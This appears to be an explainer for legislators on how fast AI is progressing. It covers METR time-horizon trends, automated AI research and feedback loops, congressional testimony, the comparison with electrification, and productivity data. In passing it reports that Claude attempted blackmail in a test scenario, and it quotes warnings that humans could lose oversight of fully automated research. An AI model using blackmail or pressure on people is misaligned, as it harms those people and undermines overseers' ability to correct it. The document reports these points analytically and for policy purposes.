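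Both January estimates used the same tasks and method, but moving the starting year from 2023 to 2024 raised the projection for next year from about 190 hours to about 460. When a witness quotes a doubling time, it is worth asking what starting date it is measured from.

None of these figures is a forecast, because the formula assumes that the doubling time stays constant. It leaves out the causes of improvement in models, such as how much companies will spend on them or whether AI will speed up the research (the subject of the next section). A forecast would have to make assumptions about those causes and give a range.

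*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how hard it is even for a specialist to predict the pace of change. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest time horizon at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat under 20 hours. Because recent progress looked faster, Cotra guessed 24, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By early March METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra called the prediction much too conservative. In November the best public models reached up to 27 hours, close to the original guess. The November tasks were new and harder, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason not to revise a forecast too sharply after one model.

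It is also unclear what a 270-hour horizon would mean. That is almost seven 40-hour weeks, and most human projects of that length involve other people. In a note for METR (2026), a main author on the original paper pointed out that all of METR's tasks were self-contained. None of them would show whether a model with a very long horizon could replace someone who works with a manager and colleagues.

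A witness could put the formula into three sentences:

> "In tests, the best public AI models now succeed about half the time on software tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. METR estimates that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. Another year at that pace would bring it to about 270 hours, while a year at the slower pace of 2019 to 2025 would bring it to about 90. Nobody knows which pace will hold, and the tests cover only software, so they don't show how many jobs will change."

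This takes about half a minute to say aloud. The qualifications are inside the sentences because a separate list of caveats is easy to cut. According to Marcus in *The latest AI scaling graph*, METR's own qualifications were lost this way. He thought its 2025 technical paper was mostly responsible, but complained that METR's blog and tweets had dropped the paper's careful wording.

Following the Swiss experiment, the witness could also ask about time. METR counts a month of work as 167 hours. Rearranging the formula gives the wait until the horizon reaches that length:

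t = d × log₂(167/27)

The logarithm, which is the number of doublings needed, is about 2.6. These doublings would take a little over nine months at 3.6 months each, or about 18 months at seven months each. A committee would probably find "the difference is about nine months" easier to use than "the difference is 180 hours". The figure in months also makes it clearer that, on this measure, the fast and slow trends reach the same point within a year of each other.

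### What the time horizon leaves out

Much of the criticism of the time horizon concerns the choice of tasks. The tasks need clear instructions and answers a computer can check, and companies can train models directly on such work by rewarding success automatically. METR also looks for tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage in a year or two, which could bias the results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found in April 2026 that progress had sped up on three of four measures, but the speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

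Outside software, horizons can be very different. METR reported in January 2026 that they were similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and using a computer. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. METR also found similar exponential trends in other fields, so people who expect fast change can argue that, if those trends continue, a field with a short horizon is behind software but improving at a similar rate. People who expect slow change can reply that a field 100 times behind needs nearly seven doublings to reach software's current level, which would take almost four years at seven months each, and that organisations would still have to adopt the technology after that.

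METR uses the 50% threshold because it can estimate the middle of the curve with far fewer tasks than the top. Measuring horizons at 99% reliability would require about 300 very different tasks in each band of task length, almost none of them faulty. But few employers would hand work to a model that fails half the time unless they could easily spot the failures. According to the METR note, some tasks are worth automating only if reliability is above 98%. METR reports similar growth in its 80% and 50% horizons and expects the same at higher levels of reliability, although the 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% one. Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of work that people can delegate, because a model that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

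Changing the tasks can change the measured trend even if the models stay the same. In its January 2026 revision, METR corrected some tasks, removed others and added enough new ones to bring the total from 170 to 228. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thought the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. Someone who compares the doubling time of seven months from March 2025 with the 3.6 months from November 2026 and concludes that progress is almost twice as fast may be right that it has sped up, but part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks and years.

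The human times are uncertain too, especially for long tasks. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that took eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR relied on a tiny and biased sample of its own peers, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. METR largely agrees with that conclusion.

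Witkin's objection to the sample is serious for the horizons themselves but less so for the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor does not change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler did not test for the possible bias that would arise if METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time wrong as well.

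This matters for testimony because, on an exponential trend, an error in the level shifts the dates by a fixed amount. If today's true horizon is about 12 hours instead of 27, the estimate is too high by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, and a trend that doubles every 3.6 months will reach each later level about four months late. An error in the doubling time is worse, because its effect grows every year. To overturn the argument and not just postpone it, a sceptic has to show that the doubling time is wrong or will not last.

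### From tests to real work

Scores on a test can also rise faster than performance on the work the test is meant to represent. The contractors METR times are usually unfamiliar with the task, like a new employee. Someone who already knows the software would often be much quicker, so a task that METR counts as 27 hours may take far less time for the person who normally does it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents (AI models that carry out tasks with tools) succeeded on 46% of its own researchers' tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. By these figures, the agents succeeded half the time on tasks of about three hours or a little less, roughly a tenth of METR's figure. The success rate also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing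 some kinds of code.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data like these to argue against METR's chart. Naam estimates that, at 80% success, AI handles tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Estimates that extend METR's results to newer models are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks, so the OpenAI gap was even larger before the adjustment.

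If the gap between tests and real work stays at a constant multiple, it adds another fixed delay before AI can do the real work. A tenfold gap is 3.3 doublings, or one year at the November pace. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than the test-based projections did. If that continues, the doubling time from METR's tests is too short for real work.

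OpenAI's figures show faster progress at lower success rates. Between March and October, success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46%, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13% to 35%. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could complete a quarter to a third of the time more than doubled in seven months. Both results can be true if agents are quickly learning to do long tasks sometimes but becoming reliable only slowly. Which result matters more to a legislator depends on the question, because an attacker may need only one success in four, while a benefits office needs nearly all its decisions to be right.

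METR's November update also included tasks that a computer cannot grade. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR called "borderline above the bar" on test design, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

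METR has also measured whether AI makes programmers faster, which is closer to what an employer would want to know. In early 2025 it ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well, allowing AI tools for some tasks and not others. The AI tools of the time made the developers 19% slower. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports this result alongside the exponential growth in time horizons. The developers had expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards they still believed it had. Their mistake is a reason for caution when a company tells a committee how much time its staff think AI saves them.

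The slowdown was compatible with the time horizon, which measures what a model can do alone on a fresh, well-specified task. In the trial, experts used a model on familiar code and had to write prompts, wait and check the answers. To relate the two results, METR would need detailed records of how long people spend on each of those steps.

METR (2026) revisited the question in February with newer data. It thought that AI tools had probably begun to speed developers up, but it could not say reliably by how much. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some avoided the trial or held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. As a result, the trial probably understated the benefit. A witness who, in late 2026, cites the 19% slowdown as evidence about current models is using an old number, as is one who still gives seven months as the latest doubling time.

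## Explaining why the pace itself could rise

METR's published doubling time for the time horizon has fallen from about seven months to about 3.6 months. A witness who tells legislators that it may keep falling has to explain why. The usual explanation is that AI systems now do part of the research that produces better AI systems, so progress in AI could speed up further progress. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence.

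People call this recursive self-improvement, but they use the term in two senses. Broadly, it means that AI does a growing share of AI research, which is already happening. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term only for a system that can design and develop its own successor without people, and the company says it has not reached that point. Two witnesses who agree on every fact could therefore give a committee conflicting testimony, one saying that recursive self-improvement has begun and the other that it may never happen. "Full automation of AI research" is a clearer name for the narrow sense.

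### From writing code to choosing experiments

AI took over the coding first. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer contributed eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

AI can also run some experiments from start to finish. In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. On the project's scale, 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of running time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every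 experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

For full automation, AI would also have to decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an idea. Anthropic tested a small part of this using 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared the answer with the researcher's choice. It rated the answer from Anthropic's best model better than the researcher's choice in 51% of cases for the November 2025 model and 64% for the April 2026 model. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, the 64% does not show that Claude has better judgment than its researchers.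 The increase between the two models is more informative, though the judge was also a Claude model.

Some of the remaining jobs have little to do with science. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* points out that AI may write all the code long before it can negotiate for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised.

The feedback starts when a company uses a new model to help build the next one. If that help shortens the research, the next model arrives sooner and can help more with the one after it. This can happen while people still run the research and before the company releases anything. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's recent acceleration came from internal models that finished training between July and October 2026. Legislators who judge the pace by the products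 they can try will notice a change late.

### Five doublings at three speeds

A small model shows how much the feedback could matter. Suppose that some measure of AI capability, such as the time horizon, doubles in four months. Five doublings would multiply it by 32. How long they take depends on whether each doubling takes as long as the one before:

| Each doubling takes | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
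|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same time | 4 months | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 months |
| 80% as long as the last | 4 months | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 | About 13 months |
| 25% longer than the last | 4 months | 5 | 6.3 | 7.8 | 9.8 | About 33 months |

The three cases are hard to tell apart at first. Two doublings take 8 months at a constant pace, 7.2 if the second is shorter than the first, and 9 if it is longer. METR's two estimates from January 2026 differed by six weeks only because they started from different years, so data from the first two doublings might not show which case was occurring.

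Doublings get shorter only if research speeds up by more than the next doubling gets harder. Suppose each doubling takes *a* times as much research as the last, and the research goes *s* times as fast. Each doubling then takes *a*/*s* times as long as the last. If *a* is 1.2 and *s* is 1.5, the ratio is 0.8 and the doublings get shorter. If *a* is 1.5 and *s* is 1.2, the ratio is 1.25 and they get longer. AI speeds up research in both examples, so evidence of a speedup is not enough to show that progress will accelerate. The speedup *s* also includes the effects of extra chips and staff, which companies may not be able to keep adding at the same rate.

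The acceleration cannot go on forever. If the first doubling took 4 months and each later one took 80% as long as the one before, all the doublings together would take no more than 4/(1 − 0.8) = 20 months, and capability would become infinite before the end of the second year. No real system can do this, so something would have to stop the doubling times from shrinking, but the formula can't be used to predict when. It does show why people who expect this kind of feedback talk about an explosion, while people who expect each doubling to take slightly longer than the last can look at the same evidence and expect progress to slow.

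### How the argument has reached Congress

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, raised automated AI research at a House hearing on competition with China on 25 June 2025. He said that programmers used to write each rule that software followed, but AI systems effectively write their own, and he understood that they would soon be able to do their own research and development. He asked how the United States could best use automated AI research while making sure that Chinese systems did not gain the same capability (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025).

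Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered that intelligence agencies urgently needed the resources to find out whether Chinese systems could do such research. He added that nobody would want an AI system to design its own successor if it very occasionally tried blackmail. Anthropic had reported blackmail by Claude in a test scenario. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said the danger would start once a system could build its successors, and called this a "very clear red line".

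Both answers were about who would have the capability and whether people could control it. Neither explained why automated research might make AI improve faster, though Moran, who was running out of time, had not quite asked that. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was pleased that a member had raised the subject but torn over whether Clark's blackmail example addressed the central issue. The example is easy to remember, but it would be just as good an argument if automated research went no faster than human research, so it cannot help a member judge the pace.

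A year later, in June, Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported that Anthropic itself planned to raise recursive self-improvement with lawmakers in the coming months.

The Senate subcommittee hearing of 30 September 2026 was officially about attacks by AI agents (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Rogue AI*, 2026), but two witnesses also discussed automated research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, made it central to his five-minute talk. He told the senators that AI already writes almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the companies are starting to train AI to do the rest of the research. He compared the people there now to managers with AI employees. After full automation, he said, they would be "like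 the board of directors to a company composed entirely of AIs", dependent on AI-generated explanations while everything happened "faster and faster".

The comparison suits senators, most of whom know that a board meets occasionally, sees what management chooses to show it and may learn of a problem months late. Kokotajlo also said that automated research would involve groups of AI agents hundreds of times larger than the group of about a thousand that had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That scale is closer to current use than it sounds, since Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Those agents were doing ordinary research and engineering under monitoring, so they are comparable only in number.

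But the comparison to a board of directors explains only why people might lose track of the work, not why the work would speed up. The talk didn't estimate how much AI was speeding up research at the time. The only brake it mentioned was a deliberate cut in the share of computing power that companies spend on AI research, and it left out obstacles that they might run into anyway. The phrase "almost all the code" could also mislead a senator into thinking that AI did almost all the research. Two more sentences would have helped: "Improvements will come faster and faster if each new system speeds up research by more than the next improvement gets harder. Otherwise, they will slow down, even with AI's help."

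Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, which studies AI systems that deceive people, relied more on numbers. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) describes a test in which Claude had to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude made it 3 times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. Hobbhahn then cited Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development.

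The test is a good choice because it concerns AI research itself, and because people can understand "52 times as fast" without understanding the code. Hobbhahn doesn't mention that Anthropic also published a human benchmark, in which a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Claude went from slightly below that benchmark to far above it, and this comparison means more to a layperson than either number alone. He also leaves out that Anthropic had fixed the goal and the correctness checks in advance, so Claude never had to decide what was worth doing.

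The 17-fold improvement measures the speed of the code, not the speed of AI progress. If the original code took 52 minutes to run, the 2025 version took about 17 minutes and the 2026 version took one. A researcher could run 17 times as many such experiments on the same machine with the 2026 version as with the 2025 version, but the faster code would not help with thinking of them or interpreting them. The gain also depends on how slow the original code was, and engineers have presumably already removed much of the waste from the code behind the largest models. The best outside estimate is that, over roughly the same year, Anthropic's models as a whole improved about twice as fast as before.

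### Measurements from inside Anthropic

The 26% figure comes from a company index that Anthropic introduced in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

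Anthropic reviewed internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate how much of its AI R&D work AI had done. By this method, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges two weaknesses, the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work. Ratings based on Slack messages also probably depend on what staff write down.

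Even if the 26% figure is exactly right, it measures a share of the work, not the speed. If it were a share of working time, Claude did that part instantly, and everything else took as long as before, the whole would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. A tenfold speedup would require AI to eliminate 90% of the time, so the tasks AI cannot yet do matter more as it takes over the others. In practice, AI also speeds up work that it does not lead, so the real gain could be larger than 1.35 times. Because a share cannot exceed 100%, the jump between February and August is a poor basis for extrapolation.

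The best evidence on speed comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that figure very uncertain too. If the figure is right, Anthropic would have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help from AI.

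Most of the help came from AI working as an assistant. In informal polls on Slack, staff using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into answering and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. The developers' mistake in METR's 2025 trial is another reason to doubt these estimates.

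Researchers disagree about how much faster staff would have to work to double the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about five times and says the AI Futures Project's model implies around eight. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the gain it was then observing. Its staff reported a fourfold gain, so the requirement would be about 40 times. METR's results are evidence against that figure, because the pace roughly doubled when even the staff's own estimates of their gain were only about 12 times. The results don't show whether five or eight is closer, because nobody has measured the true gain in productivity.

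The pace can also rise for reasons unrelated to feedback. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities had been growing almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. At that time, AI wrote very little of Anthropic's code. Epoch AI notes that the speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. METR measured Anthropic's recent acceleration against the period after that speedup, so it is in addition to the one Epoch AI found.

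*Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that part of the recent acceleration may have come from the unusually large size of one model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview. If so, later models might return to a slower pace. But METR still found the acceleration after including three newer internal models, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

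Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this by saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to appear to be moving fast. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, so a staff member who relied on that report would have underestimated the pace.

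### What might hold the pace down

Researchers need chips to test ideas, and AIs doing research would have to share them. Kokotajlo told the senators that, by recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing power for AI research and development. Moving the rest to research would only roughly double the supply for research and leave nothing for customers. Beyond that, companies would have to wait for new chips, electricity and grid connections, all of which Anthropic lists as possible limits.

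People who expect acceleration reply that AI can find ways to do more with the same chips, as in the test that Hobbhahn described. METR's finding about training compute gives them some support, because progress sped up while computing power grew no faster than before. The finding doesn't show whether progress could speed up if computing power stopped growing, and no company has tried that.

Slow experiments are a related problem, because training a large model takes a long time even if an AI system thought of the idea quickly. Anthropic's own reasoning supports this objection. The company answers the complaint that AI lacks the judgment to choose research problems by arguing that progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments researchers can run and how fast. If that is true, adding more AI researchers will help less and less once all the available chips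 are in use.

The reply is that much of the delay is avoidable. Researchers can try ideas on small models first, abandon bad ones earlier and repair failures faster. In an example from Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours, which would normally have taken two to three days. Savings like these could shorten research considerably, but each delay can be removed only once, and the computations still take time to run on the chips.

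A third objection is that ideas get harder to find. Researchers usually make the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work, which the factor *a* represents in the model above. Anthropic accepts that its exponential trends may turn out to be S-curves, which rise steeply and then flatten. Getting past such a limit might take an idea as important as the Transformer, the design behind all current leading models, and ideas like that come years apart. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because every capability it can measure has so far followed the same curve, which has not yet begun to flatten. In reply to the separate objection about AI's judgment, it also argues that progress between such ideas mostly comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude does this well.

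Recent forecasts have underestimated how much AI would speed up progress. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. METR now sees no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in that conclusion because it changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the review, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of them. Even a year without obvious trouble would not refute the sceptics, because in the slowing case above, the second doubling takes only one month longer than the first.

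## Comparing AI with electricity and other general-purpose technologies

Even if research at AI companies keeps speeding up, hospitals, farms and insurers could take a long time to use the results. Witnesses often compare AI with electricity to show legislators how much might change outside the AI industry. The comparison shows how widely AI could be used, but it is a poor guide to how soon. Electric motors transformed American factories only about 40 years after the first commercial power stations opened.

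### Three marks of a general-purpose technology

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the three marks of a general-purpose technology in the 1990s: wide use, continuing improvement and further inventions. The further inventions come because the technology makes research more productive in the industries that use it. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, quote Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's example of the electric motor, which saved energy and also let engineers design better factories.

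AI most clearly has the second mark, continuing improvement, as the growth in METR's time horizon shows.

The first mark is harder to judge, because an industry can use a technology without depending on it. An insurer whose staff ask a chatbot to tidy their emails uses AI, but one that has rebuilt its claims department around AI depends on it. Most sectors probably use AI, but far fewer are likely to depend on it.

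There is growing evidence for the third. Researchers were already using AI to develop drugs and design computer chips by 2023, and AI now does part of the research behind new AI models. Electricity had no real equivalent of AI's role in AI research, because electric motors powered the workshops that made electric motors but did not design them.

The term "general-purpose technology" is looser than it sounds. Another group of economists used four similar criteria and produced a long list that included the waterwheel, the laser and the factory system. David and Wright doubted that history had been long enough for so many separate revolutions.

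### The comparison in Congress

Legislators have heard the comparison for years. In September 2020, staff of the House Budget Committee (2020) wrote in a briefing that economists saw AI as analogous to the steam engine, electrification, the internal combustion engine and computing. Two days later, Jason Matheny, then director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told the committee in *Machines, Artificial Intelligence, & the Workforce* (2020) that AI was a general-purpose technology with possible uses from farming to national security. In the full testimony, which CSET published, he also offered some reassurance, saying that every technology since the Industrial Revolution had changed the labour market and that the country had adapted.

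On 22 June 2023 Frank Lucas, who chaired the House science committee, opened a hearing by saying that many experts believed AI was "as transformative as the internet and electricity" (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Matheny, testifying again, now as head of the research organisation RAND, distinguished AI's speed from its breadth, saying it stood out "both for its rate of progress and for its scope of applications" (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). Clement Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, suggested that AI might create value faster than the internet had.

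On 4 June 2024, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told the Joint Economic Committee that AI was the "most important general-purpose technology of our era". The phrase comes from a 2017 article by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance*, Thierer (2024) added that AI could drive "explosive economic growth". *Transcript* (Miller 2024) shows that he made both claims in his spoken statement as well as the written one, so members heard them even if they had not read his testimony.

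Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, used the label at a House Oversight roundtable on 16 April 2026. He was the only one of these speakers to pair it with a number that members could check, an economy 22% larger by 2045.

These speakers had different priorities. Lucas wanted the United States to stay ahead in research, Matheny wanted safety tests for large models, Thierer wanted Congress to hold off on new rules, and Atkinson was worried about public resistance to data centres. All of them could use the same comparison because it presents AI as important but leaves open what to do about it. Another witness in 2024, the hospital doctor Brian Miller, argued for restraint by comparing heavy regulation now to putting airbags in cars in 1920. His comparison is partly a claim about speed, since it assumes that AI is at the stage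 cars had reached in 1920 and will take about as long to mature.

### One extra percentage point

Atkinson's figure is a useful corrective to the word "revolution". If productivity grows one percentage point a year faster than it otherwise would, and people work the same hours, then after *n* years the economy is about 1.01ⁿ times as large as it would have been. For 20 years,

1.01²⁰ ≈ 1.22

so the economy is 22% larger. That means larger than it would have been in 2045 without the boost, not larger than today. If productivity would have grown 1.5% a year, it would rise by about 35% over the 20 years without the boost and 64% with it.

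This is a large gain. Atkinson calculated that it would cut the annual federal deficit by $640 billion. But it would arrive slowly, making the economy 1% larger than otherwise after one year, about 5% after five and about 10% after ten. When a House member elected at the start faced the voters again two years later, the economy would be 2% larger than otherwise, and most voters would struggle to notice the difference.

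Thierer's "explosive" growth would be much faster. His written statement cites a 2021 report by the researcher Tom Davidson, who used the term for growth of around 30% a year. At that rate an economy grows by 22% in about nine months. Two witnesses can therefore both call AI a general-purpose technology but disagree about whether a given change will take nine months or 20 years. A member can find out which they mean by asking for the annual growth rate.

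### How factories took up electricity

The economic historian Paul David wrote the best-known account of electrification. Usable light bulbs appeared in 1879, and Thomas Edison built power stations in New York and London in 1881. In 1899, only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories (David 1990).

The horsepower figures that Atack and Bateman compiled in *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment* cover the next decade. The first three shares below are calculated from those figures, and the last two come from David and Wright.

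| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power |
|---|---|
| 1899 | About 5% |
| 1904 | About 12% |
| 1909 | About 25% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% |

The total power of these motors grew exponentially between 1899 and 1909, doubling roughly every three years and increasing almost tenfold overall. Yet total factor productivity in American manufacturing, which measures output relative to the labour and capital used, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before 1919. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year.

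The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* explains what factory owners had to change. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long steel shaft, and belts and gears carried the power from the shaft to every machine. The building had to be strong enough to hold the shaft, the machines had to stand close to it, and the engine had to run even if only one machine was in use. Many owners who switched to electricity just replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. They were often disappointed with the savings, and until about 1910 many other owners considered electricity but chose steam.

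An intermediate arrangement, "group drive", used several motors, each turning a shorter shaft for a group of machines. The large gains came with "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. Without overhead shafts, factories could be lighter, single-story buildings, with machines arranged in the order materials passed through them. Managers could change one department without stopping the others. Workers also had more control over their own machines, so firms had to hire, train and pay them differently.

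Factory owners had good reasons to wait before switching to electricity. David and Wright attribute most of the delay to old factories that still worked and were unprofitable to replace. Electricity from central power stations also didn't become much cheaper until after about 1914. Someone also had to work out the details for each kind of factory, and Pethokoukis (2023), in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, quotes David on the need to build up a "cadre of experienced factory architects and electrical engineers".

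The boom of the 1920s had other causes besides electricity. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and the hourly wage in industry, relative to other prices, was 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade before. Expensive labour gave employers a stronger reason to reorganise, and good conditions for investment helped them pay for new buildings. The delay might have been quite different with cheaper credit in 1905 or more immigration in 1920, so there is no reason to treat 40 years as the natural period for a general-purpose technology.

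People who cite electrification as evidence of slow change often leave out the faster productivity growth that followed. Manufacturing productivity grew by less than 1% a year in the three slow decades, which adds up to under 35%. In the 1920s it grew by 76%, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries. A legislator who had concluded from the figures in 1915 that electricity was overrated would have been wrong within ten years.

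### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson and colleagues generalise this pattern as the productivity J-curve. According to The Decoder's summary, companies that adopt a major technology must first restructure their work, train people and build new business models, and measured productivity drops while they do so. It later rises above its starting point, which gives the curve its J shape.

For example, suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit of output a day. It takes five of them off their usual work to redesign its procedures around AI. Output falls to 95 units a day, and measured productivity falls by 5%, because statisticians don't count the new procedures as output. When the redesign is finished, all 100 go back to work and produce 110 units a day. The firm is now 10% more productive than at the start, but someone who measures from the low point will overstate the gain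 as almost 16%.

Computers seem to have followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. By about 2000 productivity was picking up. Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found that many companies had gained little from computers, while those that reorganised had gained a lot. Jovanovic and Rousseau's *General purpose technologies* (2005) finds that productivity growth slowed at the start of both the electrical and the computer eras.

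The J-curve is weak testimony because almost any productivity figure fits it. Low productivity can be explained by firms investing, and high productivity by the investment paying off. But productivity would also be low if the technology didn't help much. To make the claim testable, a witness has to say which companies have finished reorganising and whether they are doing better than similar companies that haven't started.

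### American productivity in 2025 and 2026

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued that the United States was leaving the investment phase and entering a "harvest phase". The Bureau of Labor Statistics had just cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Because the economy had kept growing, Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity had risen about 2.7% that year, nearly double the average of the previous decade (Fortune, 2026).

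Part of the case weakened within days, when the official figure for economic growth in the last quarter of 2025 was published on 20 February. It was 1.4%, held down partly by a government shutdown, while the Fortune article had given a tracking estimate of 3.7%. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* also found that the gap between growth in output and growth in jobs was not very unusual, since it has been at least two percentage points in nearly a third of the years since 1950. Legislators should know that Brynjolfsson co-founded an AI consulting firm, though this doesn't affect the arithmetic.

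*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, a CSIS paper by the economist Philip Luck, offers a more detailed challenge. American labour productivity grew about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown about 2.4% a year since 2022. But productivity is output divided by hours, so its growth can speed up because output grows faster or because hours grow more slowly. Since 2022, output has grown at about its old pace while growth in hours has slowed sharply. In the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose from about 3% a year to about 5%.

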